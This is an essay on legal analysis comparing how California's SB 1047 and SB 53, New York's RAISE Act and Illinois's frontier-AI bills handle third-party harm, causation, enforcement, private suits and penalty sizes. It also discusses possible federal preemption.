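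SB 53 does not have SB 1047's separate category for derivative models, which caused much trouble. Under SB 53, releasing a model includes making it available for others to modify, so a developer that publishes its weights has to consider how people might modify them. A start-up that fine-tunes the model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own computing.

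### New York's rule on intervening human actors

SB 1047 had no specific rule for harm that someone other than the developer chose to inflict, and CalChamber complained about this in August 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had such a rule.

The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as the legislature passed it, was much closer to SB 1047 than the law that will take effect is. It required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But harm done by "an intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced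 the harm.

The bill as introduced had been harder on developers. It counted the harm if their activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely".

The later test would have answered CalChamber's objection about "intervening third parties" more directly than anything in SB 1047. It would also have created new disputes, including one over the word "probable". Anyone can foresee that some user will ask a chatbot for help with a crime, but any particular mass killing is unlikely. A developer could have argued that terrorism was a possible consequence of releasing its model, not a probable one. The state would have replied that courts have long used "probable consequence" for outcomes a sensible person would guard against, and that the drafters could not have meant to exclude the disasters the bill was about.

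The condition on prevention fits Alder's case well, because the terrorists' attack would not have counted against the company if no reasonable safeguard would have stopped them. It is a poor fit for open models, because a developer that had published its model's weights could have claimed that misuse it could not prevent was not a critical harm. That would have rewarded the form of release that is hardest to control. The state's best reply would have been that keeping the weights private is itself a security measure.

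The rewritten act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, does not contain the test. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the "materially contribute" exclusion. It keeps a clause from the first version under which nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm.

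That clause is much weaker than the deleted test because it preserves an argument without specifying when the argument succeeds. It also has little effect under the final act, because the state can collect a fine without proving harm. It might matter when a court sets the amount of the fine, since that depends on the severity of the violation and a prosecutor may point to a disaster that followed.

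### Who can sue

SB 1047 said only that the Attorney General "may" sue. SB 53 is firmer and provides that the state recovers its civil penalties in an action "brought only by the Attorney General". Both versions of New York's RAISE Act go further and state that nothing in them creates a private right of action, so readers don't need case law such as *Moradi-Shalal* to tell whether private parties could sue under the Act.

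In SB 53, the word "only" applies to the penalties in that section, and no clause rules out private suits in general. Under *Rose v. Bank of America*, a customer who lost money because of a developer's false safety statement might still sue under the Unfair Competition Law. A district attorney might too, arguing that that law's fines of up to $2,500 per violation are not the penalties SB 53 reserves for the Attorney General. The developer would have a stronger counterargument than under SB 1047, since "only" suggests that legislators wanted one enforcer.

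SB 53 keeps a right to sue for employees. It protects workers responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report dangers or violations. If a worker proves that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. SB 53 covers fewer workers than SB 1047 would have, because legislators removed contractors. The RAISE Act has no such protection for employees.

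In New York, both the Attorney General and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services have power over developers. The office can make rules and fine a company $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without an up-to-date disclosure statement.

Neither law authorizes the Attorney General to seek a court order before anyone is hurt, which might have been the most useful power in SB 1047. The first version of the RAISE Act included injunctions, but the rewrite removed them. California's Attorney General would have to rely on other law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, to stop a release.

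### Smaller penalties

An earlier draft of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million, which was later cut to $1 million. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists this cut among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with dropping mandatory outside audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

New York made a similar cut. The final act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, where the first version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original New York figures match what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that only just reached its $100 million threshold:

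First violation: 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million

Subsequent violation: 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million

For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's income. In the earlier example, a company saved $5 million by skipping its tests. Suppose its framework had promised those tests and the state had a 50 percent chance of finding out. The expected penalty under SB 53 would be:

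0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

That is a tenth of what the company saved, but 33 times the expected $15,000 penalty under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not require the state to wait for harm. Possible damages under SB 1047 could have closed or reversed that gap. The amount owed under SB 53 also depends on how courts count violations. The law does not explain this, so a company that skipped ten promised tests might owe one fine or ten.

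| Point in dispute | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and crimes by models, $500 million of damage was also enough | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
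| Kinds of harm | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by loosely supervised models, comparable grave harms | Weapons, cyberattacks and four crimes by unsupervised models, escape from control | Weapons, crimes by unsupervised models | Same as SB 53 |
| Causation | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Harm by a third party | No separate rule | No separate rule | Counted only if it met three conditions | No separate rule, but the developer may argue that somebody else was responsible |
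| Harm needed for a fine | Yes, or an imminent threat, for the largest penalty | No | No | No |
| What the Attorney General can seek | Penalties, injunctions, damages | Penalties | Penalties, injunctions | Penalties |
| Private suits | Not mentioned, except for employees | Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties; employees can sue over retaliation | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

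### Illinois

Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word, including the exclusion for harm to which a model "did not materially contribute". But it combines that definition with duties like those in SB 1047. Large developers would have to put appropriate safeguards in place before releasing a model, and could not use or release one that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The maximum fine would be $1 million, and the bill does not mention private suits.

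A dispute about "materially contribute" would therefore matter more under SB 3261 than in California, because it could decide whether a company was allowed to release its model. The bill's sponsor introduced it on February 3, 2026, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) showed no votes on it by mid-May.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law has the same penalties as New York's, requires outside audits from 2028 and expressly denies a private right of action. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers added that denial by amendment, which suggests that private suits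 were still a concern in 2026.

### What better drafting could not fix

The wording of the new laws makes several misreadings hard to defend, including the claim that the RAISE Act lets private persons sue. Because each law lists its offenses, it is also hard to claim that a catastrophe alone leads to a fine, or that the state can do nothing until one happens.

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act avoid the dispute over SB 1047 only partly through better wording. Li, Ng and CalChamber were arguing about how careful a developer had to be to stop other people from doing harm. Neither law imposes that duty, so neither needed wording to explain it. The first version of the RAISE Act did impose it, and its rule on intervening actors would have taken years of litigation to clarify.

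A 2025 interview in TechCrunch still described SB 1047 as a bill that would have made companies liable for the harms of their AI systems. This omits the enrolled text's condition that a company had to break one of the bill's rules first. The contrast with SB 53 may have encouraged the mistake, because someone told that SB 53 creates no liability for harms could easily assume that its predecessor would have created liability for all of them.

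In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Skadden warned that the RAISE Act could be a target. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

Such a rule, read narrowly, would hardly affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which penalize developers for their own missing reports, false statements and broken promises. SB 1047 would have been a harder case, because the Attorney General would have argued that its largest penalty was for the developer's own violation, and the developer would have argued that it owed the money only because a criminal had used its model. Congress would also have to make clear whether "penalizing" includes an ordinary negligence suit. If it does,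 the rule would protect developers from liability that existed before California's AI safety bills.
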